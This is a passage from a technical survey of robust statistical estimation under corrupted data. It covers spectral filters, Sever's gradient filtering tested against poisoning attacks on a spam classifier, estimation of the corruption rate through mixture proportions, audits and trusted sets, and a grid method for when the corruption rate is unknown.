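2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining records.
3. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
4. If the variance in that direction is close to its clean value, return the mean and stop.
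5. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean in that direction, remove records with high scores, and go back to step 2.

Step 5 can draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score and remove every record at or above it. A record's chance of removal is then proportional to its score. If bad records account for most of the total score, the filter removes more bad records than good ones on average.

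In the one-dimensional example, each bad record is at 10 and has a score of 9.5² = 90.25, while the clean records average 1.25. The bad records are 5 percent of the data but account for 79 percent of the total score. Because they share the highest score, the filter removes all of them in the first round, along with about 1.4 percent of the clean records on average. The variance is then close to 1 or slightly below, so the filter stops.

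The filter can miss bad records that point in random directions, which look like clean ones, because their effects on the mean largely cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the error of the mean is at most of order s + √(ελ), where s is the most that deleting a fraction ε of the clean sample can move its mean. For normal data, s is of order ε√log(1/ε). In the one-dimensional example, a variance of 1.2 or less would limit the shift of the mean to about 0.11.

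This check needs a large sample, because chance alone inflates the highest variance when d is large relative to n. The theoretical guarantee requires a constant multiple of d/ε² records, and d/ε² is 4 million in the example with 10,000 coordinates. In simulations reported in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the filter's error beyond ordinary sampling noise stayed almost constant as the dimension grew, while the competing methods' excess error increased.

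Newer versions gradually lower the weights of suspicious records instead of deleting them. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses four such methods, each of which computes one top eigenvector per step. The analyst limits the share of the data that the weights can remove to slightly more than the share of bad records. The guarantees require this limit to be below one third. Earlier work had shown that above one third the search can stop at weights arbitrarily far from the best ones, and all four methods showed the same threshold in experiments.

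### What fast algorithms achieve for the mean

The best achievable error depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. The table gives the error that polynomial-time algorithms reach with enough records, in standard deviations of the clean data and ignoring constant factors. The errors in the last three rows hold even when an adaptive adversary replaces records, so they also hold under TV corruption.

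| Assumption about the clean data | Corruption | Error | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | Huber | ε | 0.05 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, known covariance | replacement | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | replacement | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 |
| Bounded variance only | replacement | √ε | 0.22 |

Under each of these assumptions, no estimator can improve on the error by more than a constant factor, except when the data are exactly normal and the corruption is TV or replacement. In that case, slow methods such as Tukey's median reach an error of ε, but the evidence discussed earlier suggests that no fast method can.

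An unknown covariance matrix is a bigger obstacle. Oliveira and colleagues reach the optimal rates without knowing how heavy the tails are, but only if they know the covariance matrix or know that the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise, even for normal data, their bound has an extra term of order √ε times the largest standard deviation in any direction, where √ε is about 0.22 at ε = 0.05. The filter compares the highest variance with its clean value, and without that value it cannot be used to distinguish moderate corruption from natural spread. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that no efficient method of this kind can avoid the extra term unless the sample size grows roughly like d².

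Missing records can also create such gaps. For the milder kind of subtraction described earlier, Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that any algorithm that reaches an arbitrarily small error must either run for a very long time or use far more data than the statistical minimum.

### Fast algorithms for regression

For linear regression under Huber's model, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that an estimator based on regression depth, a counterpart of Tukey's median, achieves the best possible error but is intractable to compute. This error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The fast algorithm mentioned earlier achieves the same error when the inputs are independent with equal variances.

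If the covariance of the inputs is unknown, the accuracy of fast methods depends on the condition number κ, the largest variance of the inputs in any direction divided by the smallest. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) compares the known algorithms under adaptive replacement and adds a new one. The table shows three of the trade-offs, ignoring constants and logarithms in the sample sizes. "Error" means the typical error of the model's predictions.

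| Method | Records needed | Error | Error at ε = 0.01, κ = 5 | Required ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the covariance first | d²/ε² | σε·log(1/ε) | 0.05σ | below a constant |
| Robust gradient descent | d/ε | σκ√ε | 0.50σ | below about 1/κ² |
| New method (2026) | d/ε⁴ | σ√(εκ) | 0.22σ | below about 1/κ |

With about d² records, an algorithm can robustly estimate the covariance and rescale the inputs so that κ is close to 1. The new method avoids this step and runs in time almost proportional to the size of the data when κ and ε are fixed, but it needs fewer records than the first approach only if d exceeds 1/ε², which is 400 inputs at ε = 0.05 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

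Adil and colleagues also give evidence that the new method's error is close to the best that fast algorithms can achieve. An efficient statistical query algorithm with an error well below σ√(εκ) needs query answers as precise as estimates from about d² records. This bound is informative only if ε is at least of order 1/log d.

According to a second result, when εκ is large, efficient algorithms may need about ε²d² or dε²κ² records, whichever is smaller, to do much better than setting all the slopes to zero. This result rests on low-degree polynomials, so the earlier caution about them applies. It holds even for Huber contamination, so the problem would not become easy if the adversary could no longer delete or replace records.

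### Filtering gradients during training

Most models have no closed-form fit and are trained by following the average gradient of the loss. Bad records affect training only through that average, so a robust estimate of the mean can limit their effect. The direct approach, robust gradient descent (in the table above), replaces the average gradient with a robust estimate at every step.

The limit on ε comes from the error in the estimated gradient. In regression, when the current slopes are a distance r from the true ones, the robust gradient estimate has an error of order r√ε. If the largest input variance is 1, the true gradient can be as small as r/κ. Unless ε is below about 1/κ², the error can therefore exceed the gradient, and training may stop improving or move in the wrong direction.

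Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed a cheaper method that filters records only after training has converged. It works with any standard training procedure:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of each record's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each record by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
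5. Remove the records with the highest scores and retrain, and repeat until the variance is no longer unusually high.

At the fitted parameters, the total gradient of the corrupted records cancels that of the clean records. When there are few corrupted records and many clean ones, this can happen only if the corrupted gradients are large and point in similar directions, and the filter searches for this pattern.

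The earlier logistic regression example shows why gradients are better than losses for identifying bad records. There, 1 percent of the records had an input of 50 and a wrong label, which reduced the slope from 2 to 0.02. At that fit, a bad record's loss is only about twice a clean record's, but its gradient has a magnitude of about 37, while no clean record's exceeds 0.51. Removing the records with large gradients restores the slope of 2.

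In theory, Sever finds parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss is at most of order σ√ε, where σ² now bounds the variance of the clean gradients in every direction. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters. For a convex loss over a bounded set of parameters, it limits how far the true average loss is above its minimum. For other losses, such as those of neural networks, a small gradient does not guarantee a good model.

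Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on spam detection with Enron emails. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features each and tested it on 1,035 others. They added bad records to the training data using 96 different settings of a published poisoning attack designed to evade outlier detection. Sever removed records in two rounds. The competing defences either removed records with large losses, large gradients or unusual inputs, or fitted the model to random subsets of the data.

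On clean data, the test error was 3 percent. With 1 percent bad records, Sever's error was 7.34 percent under the attack that raised it most, while the alternatives' errors ranged from 13.43 to 20.48 percent. No single attack defeated all the alternatives, so an analyst who knew the attack could have chosen a simpler defence that worked.

At 3 percent bad records, Sever's error rose to 13.53 percent. The error stayed at or below 7 percent on 42 of the 48 attacks examined, but was much larger on the other six. In those six cases, the first fitted model classified some bad records correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them until it had removed other bad records. With a third round of filtering, the error was at most 7.4 percent on all six attacks.

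A second experiment used ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large slopes, to predict the activity of drug compounds. The training set had 3,084 compounds with 410 features each, and the researchers added 10 percent bad records. Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 for training on the original data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly discarded good records, which gave the bad ones more weight.

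The defences had some help in these experiments. The researchers used the true corruption rate to decide how many records to remove, and they tuned the regularisation strength on clean data. They searched over the settings of existing attacks, but a new attack designed specifically against Sever might do more damage.

Sever also assumes that clean gradients do not vary much in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have a few directions with naturally high variance. A small group of genuine but unusual records, such as reviews in a rare dialect, can create such a direction, and the filter may then remove that group instead of the corruption.

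## Measuring the corruption rate and its source

The spectral filter, Sever and OWL all take the corruption rate ε, or an upper bound on it, as input. Under Huber's model, the analyst cannot estimate ε from the same data without either restricting the contaminating distribution Q or using outside information, such as records of known quality or a log of where each record came from.

### Why the data alone don't determine ε

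The earlier example turned a corruption rate of 3 percent into 5 percent by counting some clean records as part of Q. The same step works for any γ between 0 and 1−ε:

(1−ε)P + εQ = (1−ε−γ)P + (ε+γ)Q′, where Q′ = (εQ + γP)/(ε+γ)

In the example, γ = 0.02. When γ = 1−ε, the corruption rate is 1 and Q′ is the distribution of the whole file. So no dataset, however large, can rule out a corruption rate higher than the true one.

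An analyst who knows P exactly can at least find a lower limit. Physicists sometimes know the background distribution of their measurements, for example. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, define ε_min as the smallest rate that is compatible with the data, and show that for continuous distributions

ε_min = ε × (1 − the smallest value of q(x)/p(x))

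Suppose P is N(0, 1) and Q is Tukey's contaminating distribution, which has the same centre and three times the standard deviation. The ratio q/p is smallest at the centre, where it is 1/3. If ε is 5 percent, the data therefore have the same distribution as data with 3.3 percent corruption from a source whose density is zero at the centre.

To estimate ε_min, Patra and Sen try each candidate rate γ. They subtract (1−γ)P from the observed distribution and divide the remainder by γ. If γ is too small, the result has negative probability in some places. The estimate is the smallest γ for which the result is close to a proper distribution. They also construct a lower confidence bound that is valid at every sample size. An analyst can use it to show that at least 3 percent of a file is corrupt, for example, but not to set an upper limit on the corrupt share.

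Yes-or-no labels do not provide even a lower limit. Suppose 30 percent of a million labels are positive, and the analyst has a rate ceiling (ε_max) of 0.10, meaning that ε is unknown but no higher than that. By the bounds that Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derive, the clean share of positives can be anywhere from

(0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.222 to 0.30/0.90 = 0.333

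The two extremes are files whose corrupt labels are all positive or all negative, as in the earlier calculation with a known rate of 5 percent. When we know only a ceiling on the corruption rate, a file with no corruption and a clean share of 0.30 fits the data just as well. Under TV corruption the range is wider, from 0.20 to 0.40.

Horowitz and Manski prove a general version of this result. If P can be any distribution and the analyst knows only a ceiling below 1 on the corruption rate, the data can never rule out the hypothesis that every record is clean. They also argue that robust statistics always assumes a ceiling, often without stating it. A breakdown point, for instance, is useful only to someone who knows whether the corruption rate is above or below it.

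Before anyone has seen the data, the worst-case error of the mean is infinite, even with a ceiling on the corruption rate. Once the data are in, Horowitz and Manski can use the ceiling to bound the clean mean without assuming any shape for P. With a ceiling of 5 percent, the clean mean lies between the average of the lowest 95 percent of the records and the average of the highest 95 percent. For the earlier normal data with 5 percent of the points at 10, this range runs from 0 to 0.63.

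### Flexible models hide more corruption

In that example, an analyst who assumes a normal P can show that ε is at least 5 percent, because no normal distribution puts appreciable probability on a narrow spike. If the analyst allows P to be a mixture of two normal distributions, one component can cover the spike, and the smallest compatible rate drops to zero. Enlarging the model family can lower the smallest compatible rate but never raise it. A flexible classifier can fit wrong labels without a visible misfit, so its fit gives hardly any evidence that ε is above zero. A rigid model can make this lower limit on ε too high, because any misfit to the clean data counts towards it.

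The lower limit is most useful when clean and corrupt records differ in kind. *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* considers data whose clean values are continuous and whose corrupt values repeat a few exact numbers, as when a broken sensor keeps returning 999. Continuous measurements almost never coincide exactly, so the method can separate the repeated values and estimate their share consistently. It loses no accuracy when there are no repeated values. However, the estimated share covers only this kind of corruption.

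### Declaring in advance what Q can do

An upper limit on ε requires a restriction on Q. *CADS* (2026), a method for measuring how much language models contribute to biological screens, accepts that ε can't be estimated for an unrestricted Q. It therefore assumes, before data collection, that corruption raises a reading by at least Δ, and then calculates how likely a corrupt reading is to cross an alarm threshold.

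Such a declaration can limit ε. For example, suppose clean readings follow N(0, 1), the threshold is 3 and Δ is 4. A clean reading crosses the threshold with probability 0.00135 and a corrupt one with probability at least 0.84. If 2 percent of all readings cross it, then ε is between 1.9 and 2.2 percent. If Δ were zero, a corrupt reading could be as unlikely to cross as a clean one, and there would be no upper limit on ε.

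The conclusion is only as reliable as the declaration. A fault that lowers readings would rarely trigger this alarm and would go uncounted. *CADS* does not estimate Δ from the data, so the analyst must justify it from knowledge of the instrument.

### Mixture proportion estimation

Mixture proportion estimation replaces the restriction on Q's size or direction with a second sample that comes from one component alone. Suppose the analyst has a file with density p′(x) and also a sample of records known to be clean, which shows what p(x) looks like. Dividing the mixture density by p(x) gives

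smallest p′(x)/p(x) = (1−ε) + ε × smallest q(x)/p(x)

The left side depends only on distributions the analyst has samples from. It equals the clean share, 1−ε, if the last term is zero. Gilles Blanchard and coauthors introduced this condition in 2010 and called it irreducibility. Q is irreducible with respect to P if Q contains no part of P, meaning that no distribution R and no γ above zero satisfy Q = γP + (1−γ)R.

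In the review example, 40 percent of genuine reviews are negative. If every corrupt record is positive and 38.8 percent of the reviews in the file are negative, the clean share is 0.388/0.40 = 0.97, so ε is 0.03. If a tenth of the corrupt records are negative and ε is still 0.03, the file has 39.1 percent negatives, and the same calculation gives only 2.25 percent.

Irreducibility can hold even when P and Q produce the same values. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that it holds for two normal distributions with different centres if P's variance is at least as large as Q's, because q/p then approaches zero in one of the tails. Irreducibility fails for Tukey's contamination, where Q is wider than P.

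Records such as reviews have too many features for anyone to estimate p′/p directly. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, reduce each record to a single score. With the clean sample as the known component, their Best Bin Estimation works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the clean sample from the file, so that a higher score means a closer resemblance to the clean sample.
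2. Score records from both sets that were not used in training.
3. For each threshold, divide the share of file records at or above it by the share of clean-sample records at or above it.
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest upper confidence bound on this ratio, and report the ratio there as the clean share.

The confidence bound matters because few records score above a high threshold, which makes the ratio there noisy. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which uses the method to train a report generator, gives the formula as a plain minimum over thresholds. The minimum of many noisy ratios tends to be too low, which would overstate ε here.

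Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth if some clean records, but no corrupt ones, score above some threshold. The error shrinks like one over the square root of the smaller sample's size, and is larger if few clean records score above the threshold. Under irreducibility alone, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

Flexible networks can overfit in the first step and give some corrupt records high scores. The full method therefore alternates between estimating the clean share of the file and retraining the classifier. Each retraining leaves out that share of the file, choosing the records that most resemble the clean sample. The final classifier separates clean from corrupt records, so it also gives information about Q.

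A corruption rate of a few percent is hard to measure this way, because the method estimates the much larger clean share and subtracts it from one to get ε. In the review example, with 10,000 records in the file and 10,000 in the clean sample, the 95 percent margin of error on the clean share is about 3.3 percentage points, which is larger than ε. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 110,000 records in each.

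Starting from known bad records gives a sharper estimate. Suppose a platform has caught 1,000 of the seller's fakes, and half of them contain a phrase that genuine reviews never use. If 50 of the 10,000 records in a new file contain it, about 100 are fakes from this seller, and the 95 percent range for their share is roughly 0.7 to 1.3 percent. This method assumes the reverse condition, that P contains no part of Q, and if that is false, the estimate is too high instead of too low. The estimate also covers only the kind of corruption the platform has already caught, so it leaves out the 200 mislabeled reviews.

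### When irreducibility fails

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes three applications in which irreducibility is likely to fail. A detector used to find a radioactive source also picks up background radiation at every energy the source emits. In sales prediction, no customer profile guarantees a purchase. If people in every group underreport a health condition, no set of characteristics makes a report certain.

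Their analysis leads to a simple formula for the error. Let r be the lowest local corruption rate anywhere in the file. Mixture proportion estimation from a clean sample then returns

estimated rate = 1 − (1−ε)/(1−r)

If the true rate is 3 percent, the estimate is 2.0 percent when r is 1 percent, and zero when the corruption is spread so evenly that r is also 3 percent. More data reduce the estimate's variance but not this bias.

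Zhu and colleagues correct the bias using knowledge about part of the data. Suppose an expert establishes that records of one kind have at most a 98 percent chance of being clean, and that some have exactly that chance. The analyst randomly discards 2 percent of the records of that kind, runs any standard estimator on the remaining file, and multiplies the estimated clean share by the fraction of the file that remains. If the expert's limit is valid but higher than the true maximum, some bias may remain, but it is never larger than without the correction.

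### Labels from two noisy classes

In binary classification, it is sometimes possible to estimate the rate of wrong labels without any clean sample. The corruption in each class comes from the other class, so Q is no longer arbitrary. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) wrote *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* with physicists' data in mind. Neutron detectors also respond to gamma rays, and even a laboratory can't produce a pure sample of either.

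The error rates and both clean classes are provably identifiable under three conditions. Errors must be random within each class. The share of wrong labels among records labeled positive and the share among those labeled negative must add up to less than 1. Finally, neither clean class's distribution can be a mixture that includes the other's.

With class-conditional flips, the lowest and highest probabilities of a positive recorded label give the two flip rates. An input that is certainly negative gets a positive label with probability ρ₋, and one that is certainly positive gets it with probability 1−ρ₊. If the probability of a positive label ranges from 0.04 to 0.93 across all texts, annotators flip 4 percent of negatives and 7 percent of positives.

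This solution attributes as much of the uncertainty as possible to wrong labels. If the lowest fitted probability of a positive label is 0.04, but even the clearest negative reviews have a 2 percent chance of being truly positive, annotators flip only about 2 percent of negatives and the method overstates the noise. Estimation from a clean sample, by contrast, understates it. The extremes of a fitted probability are also sensitive to errors in the fit.

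Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, object that irreducibility is generally hard to verify and that no tests for it exist. They use two files that mix the same clean and corrupt distributions in different proportions. Suppose 2 percent of file A and 10 percent of file B are corrupt. Then

P = 1.25 × A − 0.25 × B

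because the corrupt parts cancel: 1.25 × 0.02 equals 0.25 × 0.10. The analyst doesn't know these weights, but may know two features that are independent of each other among clean records. In a mixture of clean and corrupt records, such features are usually correlated. Hirose and colleagues therefore look for the weights at which the dependence disappears, which amounts to solving a quadratic equation. Recovering both corruption rates takes a second pair of features, or the same pair, that is independent among corrupt records.

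They also provide statistical tests of the independence assumption that use only the two files. The estimates become less precise as the files' corruption rates get closer, and the method gives no estimates if the rates are equal. It recovers Q as well as ε, but only if both files have the same Q.

### Random audits

Checking a random sample of records by hand gives an estimate of ε without assuming anything about the shape of P or Q. If auditors find 15 corrupted records in a sample of 500, the estimated rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent (Wilson) interval from 1.8 to 4.9 percent. If they find none, the rate is probably below about 0.6 percent. The precision depends on the number of records checked and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

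The auditors must be able to recognise a bad record. Suppose they miss a fifth of the bad records and wrongly flag 2 percent of the good ones. If they flag 3 percent of all records, the true corruption rate is only about 1.3 percent. When ε is small, false alarms matter more than misses because there are many more good records to misjudge.

Some corrupted records look normal when examined individually. A reading that is one standard deviation too high is still an ordinary value, and a paid reviewer can write a plausible review. Auditors can identify such records only by using information from outside the dataset, for example by repeating the measurement or checking whether the reviewer bought the product.

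An audit also provides examples of Q, though not many. A type of corruption that accounts for a tenth of all corrupted records will be missing from a sample of 15 corrupted records about one time in five. The overall rate can hide a concentrated attack. In the review dataset, 160 records mention the seller's brand and 100 of those are fake, but a random audit of 500 records would include only about eight that mention the brand. An analyst who suspects the brand can separately audit 50 of the reviews that mention it, and would expect to find about 31 fakes.

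Almost any audit will miss very rare corruption. If an attacker has planted one record in a million, a random audit of 100,000 records has about a 90 percent chance of finding none of the planted records. Raising the chance of finding at least one to 95 percent takes about three million checks. Such audits can still show that ε is tiny, but a low ε gives no protection where the local corruption rate is close to 1.

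### A small trusted set

An audit also produces verified records. If they are a random sample of clean data, the analyst can estimate θ from them alone, with no error floor. A few hundred can be enough to estimate a single centre, as in the earlier comparison with an unlimited corrupted file. For models with many parameters, there are usually too few verified records to use alone, but they can help to correct the file.

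One way is to reweight the file so that it resembles the trusted set. If record x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x)/p′(x)

then the weighted average loss over the file equals, in expectation, the average loss on clean data. The formula does not involve ε. To estimate the weights, the analyst trains a classifier to tell trusted records from file records. If it gives x a probability s of being a trusted record, and there are k trusted records and n in the file, the weight is

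w(x) = (s/(1−s)) × (n/k)

In the review dataset, about 0.6 percent of genuine reviews mention the seller's brand, compared with 1.6 percent of all reviews in the file, so reviews that mention it should get a weight of about 0.38 on average. A trusted set of 1,000 reviews would contain only about six that mention the brand, so the estimated weight could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. If the classifier learns to recognise the fakes themselves, it can lower their weights further without lowering the weights of the brand's genuine reviews.

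Under Huber's model, p′(x) is at least (1−ε)p(x), so the correct weight p(x)/p′(x) cannot exceed 1/(1−ε). If the corruption rate is at most 10 percent, any estimated weight above about 1.11 must be an estimation error, and the analyst can cap it.

The same two samples give information about ε and Q. They identify ε_min, and they identify ε itself under irreducibility. An analyst who learns ε from an audit can then recover Q by subtraction:

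Q = (M − (1−ε)P)/ε

where M is again the distribution of the file. Dividing by ε magnifies every error. At ε = 0.03, a one-point error in the file's share of positive reviews changes Q's estimated share by 33 points, so small samples show only the most striking features of Q.

The trusted set must also represent all the clean data. If auditors skip ambiguous reviews or ones in a rare dialect, the weights treat such records as corrupted. Choosing records at random from the file before checking them avoids most of this problem, provided the auditors are equally accurate on every kind of record.

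### Records from known sources

Even without checking any record, an analyst may know which ones arrived together. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, whose main result concerns estimation without ε, cite a series of papers on data in batches. Most batches come entirely from the clean distribution, and a fraction ε of them can contain anything. For batches of b records, algorithms can learn the distribution to within a TV distance of order

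ε√(log(1/ε)/b)

given enough batches. Ignoring constants, at a rate of 3 percent this is 0.056 for single records and 0.0056 for batches of 100.

Larger batches help because a bad batch has to look plausible as a whole to escape detection. If 60 percent of genuine reviews are positive, the share in a clean batch of 100 has a standard deviation of about 5 points. An attacker's batches may go unnoticed if 70 percent of their reviews are positive, but will be noticed if all of them are. If 3 percent of batches are bad and contain 70 percent positives, the overall share rises by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 points if the same proportion of bad records arrive singly and are all positive.

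The share of batches that stand out is a rough lower limit on the share that are bad, and their contents show part of Q. The method assumes that all good batches follow the same distribution. Batches from hospitals with different patients, or shops with different customers, violate that assumption, and the real differences between them can look like corruption.

If the analyst also knows roughly how reliable each source is, some of the data may not be worth using. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each record i its own known corruption rate λ_i. For the centre of a one-dimensional normal distribution, they prove that the best possible squared error is of the order of the minimum, over all thresholds t, of

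1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of records with a rate of at most t. A median of the records below the best threshold achieves this. In d dimensions, their bound for a generalised median replaces 1/N(t) with d/N(t).

Suppose an analyst has 500 hand-checked records with a corruption rate of 0.5 percent, 4,500 vendor records with a rate of 2 percent, and 95,000 records scraped from the internet with a rate of 10 percent. The table gives the resulting errors in standard deviations, omitting constant factors.

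| Records used | Error in 1 dimension | Error bound in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| hand-checked | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| hand-checked and vendor | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| all | 0.100 | 0.10 |

In one dimension, the analyst should discard 95 percent of the data. In a hundred dimensions, ordinary sampling error is much larger, so the scraped records are worth keeping. Whether a source is too corrupted to use depends on the size of the model as well as the source. For high dimensions, the proven upper and lower bounds on squared error differ by a factor of √d, so a better rule than a simple threshold may exist. Chaudhuri and colleagues also propose weights that fall gradually as λ_i rises, and these sometimes did better than the threshold in preliminary experiments on synthetic data.

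The assumed rates don't have to be exact, because the guarantees hold, with a larger constant, as long as no true rate exceeds its assumed value by more than a constant factor. If the vendor's true rate is 4 percent instead of 2, the error from using the vendor's records is about 0.042, still slightly less than the error from using the hand-checked records alone. An audit that finds 15 errors in a source is accurate enough, since its interval extends only by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction from the estimate. The method doesn't estimate ε or Q, so the rates must come from audits or from a source's past performance.

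### When most records are bad

If at least half the records are corrupt, no method can reliably return a single answer from the file alone. Suppose only 20 percent of the records are clean, and they form a cluster around the true centre. An adversary can build four more clusters of the same size and shape elsewhere, and nothing in the file distinguishes the clean cluster from the others.

List-decodable learning returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. In the example, the list needs at least five entries. The analyst must supply a lower limit on the clean share, since a smaller share allows more imitations. The list alone does not determine ε or Q, because any of the clusters could be the clean one.

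The analyst can use a few trusted records to choose among the candidates, by picking the one closest to the average of those records. Researchers call this combination of trusted and untrusted data semi-verified learning. Suppose the data have 10,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, one of five candidates is exactly right, and the others are two units away from it. With nine trusted records, the chance of picking a wrong candidate is at most about 0.5 percent. The average of those nine records would be about 33 units from the true centre, but most of that error is in directions that don't affect which candidate is closest.

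The analyst can use trusted records only to choose among the candidates on the list. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the error in such results typically depends on the clean share of the large file and does not shrink as the trusted set grows. Once the analyst has chosen a candidate, the records far from it show where much of the corruption lies. The records near it may still include bad ones, so their share of the file only roughly estimates 1−ε.

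## Fitting when the corruption rate stays unknown

Sometimes nobody can audit the file, and the corruption rate stays unknown. An analyst can still use a method that takes the rate as input, but must guess its value. Below, β is the assumed rate and ε is still the true rate.

### Guessing too low or too high

Suppose again that 95 percent of the records come from N(0, 1) and the other 5 percent are bad. The table gives large-sample results for least trimmed squares (LTS) when it drops a share β of the records.

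| Assumed rate β | Estimate, bad records at 10 | Estimate, bad records at 1,000 | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.26 | 25.6 | 83% |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 7% |

At an assumed rate of 2.5 percent, half of the bad records stay in, and they can move the estimate any distance. Most robust methods guarantee an error of at most f(β) if ε is at most β, where f is a known increasing function. They give no guarantee if ε is above β.

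Guessing too high a corruption rate keeps the guarantee but reduces accuracy. At β = 20 percent, LTS needs about twice as many records as at 5 percent for the same precision. For the spectral filter, the error bound f(β) is of order β√log(1/β), so if the true rate is 1 percent and the analyst enters 20 percent to be safe, the bound is about 12 times as large as it needs to be.

The median avoids the problem because it takes no rate as input. Its efficiency is 64 percent, which is better than that of LTS when an analyst would have to assume a rate of 10 percent or more to be safe. But many of the fast methods for high dimensions require a rate.

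### The grid method

Jain and colleagues show how to turn any estimator with a guarantee of this form into a rate-free one. Their procedure is a form of Lepski's method, which chooses a tuning parameter by comparing the estimates that different values produce:

1. Choose a grid of assumed rates. Start at the highest rate the estimator can tolerate and divide repeatedly by a fixed ratio, until f(β) is too small to matter.
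2. Run the estimator once for each β on the grid, and call the result x_β.
3. Count two results as agreeing if the distance between them is at most the sum of their error bounds, f(β) + f(β′).
4. Return the result for the smallest β that agrees with the results for all larger β.

If the true corruption rate ε is no larger than either assumed rate, β or β′, both results lie within their error bounds of the true value, so they differ by at most the sum of those bounds. A larger difference therefore proves that the smaller assumed rate is below ε.

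Suppose the error bound is f(β) = 2β and five runs give these results:

| Assumed rate β | Result x_β | Error bound 2β | Range for the true value if ε ≤ β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.50 to 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| 0.025 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

The results at 0.025 and 0.05 differ by 0.52, but their error bounds add up to 0.15, so 0.025 is too low. The result at 0.05 differs from those at the three higher rates by 0.02, 0.07 and 0.22, which are within the corresponding sums of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90. The method therefore selects β = 0.05 and returns 0.08.

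### Why the error at most triples

Let θ be the true value, ε′ the smallest rate on the grid that is at least ε, and β̂ the rate that the method selects. The proof has three steps:

1. For every grid rate β from ε′ upwards, the guarantee holds, so x_β is within f(β) of θ. In particular, x_ε′ is within f(ε′) of θ. The result at ε′ therefore agrees with the results at all larger rates. Since the method selects the smallest rate with this property, β̂ is at most ε′.
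2. The result at β̂ agrees with the results at all larger rates, which include ε′ unless the two are equal. So x_β̂ is within f(β̂) + f(ε′) of x_ε′.
3. Adding the distance from x_ε′ to θ gives

|x_β̂ − θ| ≤ f(β̂) + 2f(ε′) ≤ 3f(ε′)

The last inequality holds because f is increasing. The same proof works for vectors or distributions, with any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

A coarse grid adds to the error because ε′ can exceed ε by a factor of up to the grid's ratio. With f(β) = 2β, an analyst who knows ε has an error of at most 2ε. The grid method guarantees an error of at most 12ε with a ratio of 2, where each rate is half the one before, and 6.6ε with a ratio of 1.1. Covering rates from 0.4 down to about 0.001 takes 10 runs with a ratio of 2 and 64 runs with a ratio of 1.1.

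A variant reduces the factor from three to two. It finds the smallest β whose range shares a point with the ranges for all larger β, and returns any point common to all of them. In the example, the ranges for the four largest β overlap between −0.02 and 0.18, and the range for β = 0.025 lies outside that interval. In many dimensions the ranges become balls, and finding a point common to all of them can be hard, whereas the original version only needs distances between pairs of results.

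No rule that uses only the results x_β can guarantee a factor below two. Suppose f(β) = β, and the results are 0 at β = 0.2 and 0.202 at β = 0.002. If ε is at most 0.002, the true value could be 0.2, and if ε is larger, it could be −0.2. A single answer can be within c × 0.002 of the first value and c × 0.2 of the second only if c is at least 1.98. This limit does not apply to estimators that use the records themselves, such as the median, whose worst-case bias already equals the error floor.

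### What the grid method needs

The method needs error bounds with explicit constants, but many theorems give only an order of magnitude. If the analyst in the example could prove only f(β) = 7β, the result at 0.025 would agree with all the others, and the method would return 0.60. The guarantee would still be valid but much weaker. An f that is too small is worse, because the method may reject the right rate, and the proof no longer applies.

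The bounds must also cover sampling error and hold for all the relevant runs at once. If the bound for each of 10 runs fails with probability 0.5 percent, the overall guarantee can fail with probability up to 5 percent.

Sometimes f depends on the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. For example, in a random network where an adversary controls the links of some nodes, the error bound for the probability of a link depends on that probability. Jain and colleagues first run the estimator at the highest rate on the grid, which gives a crude but valid estimate, and then use that estimate to calculate f for all the other rates.

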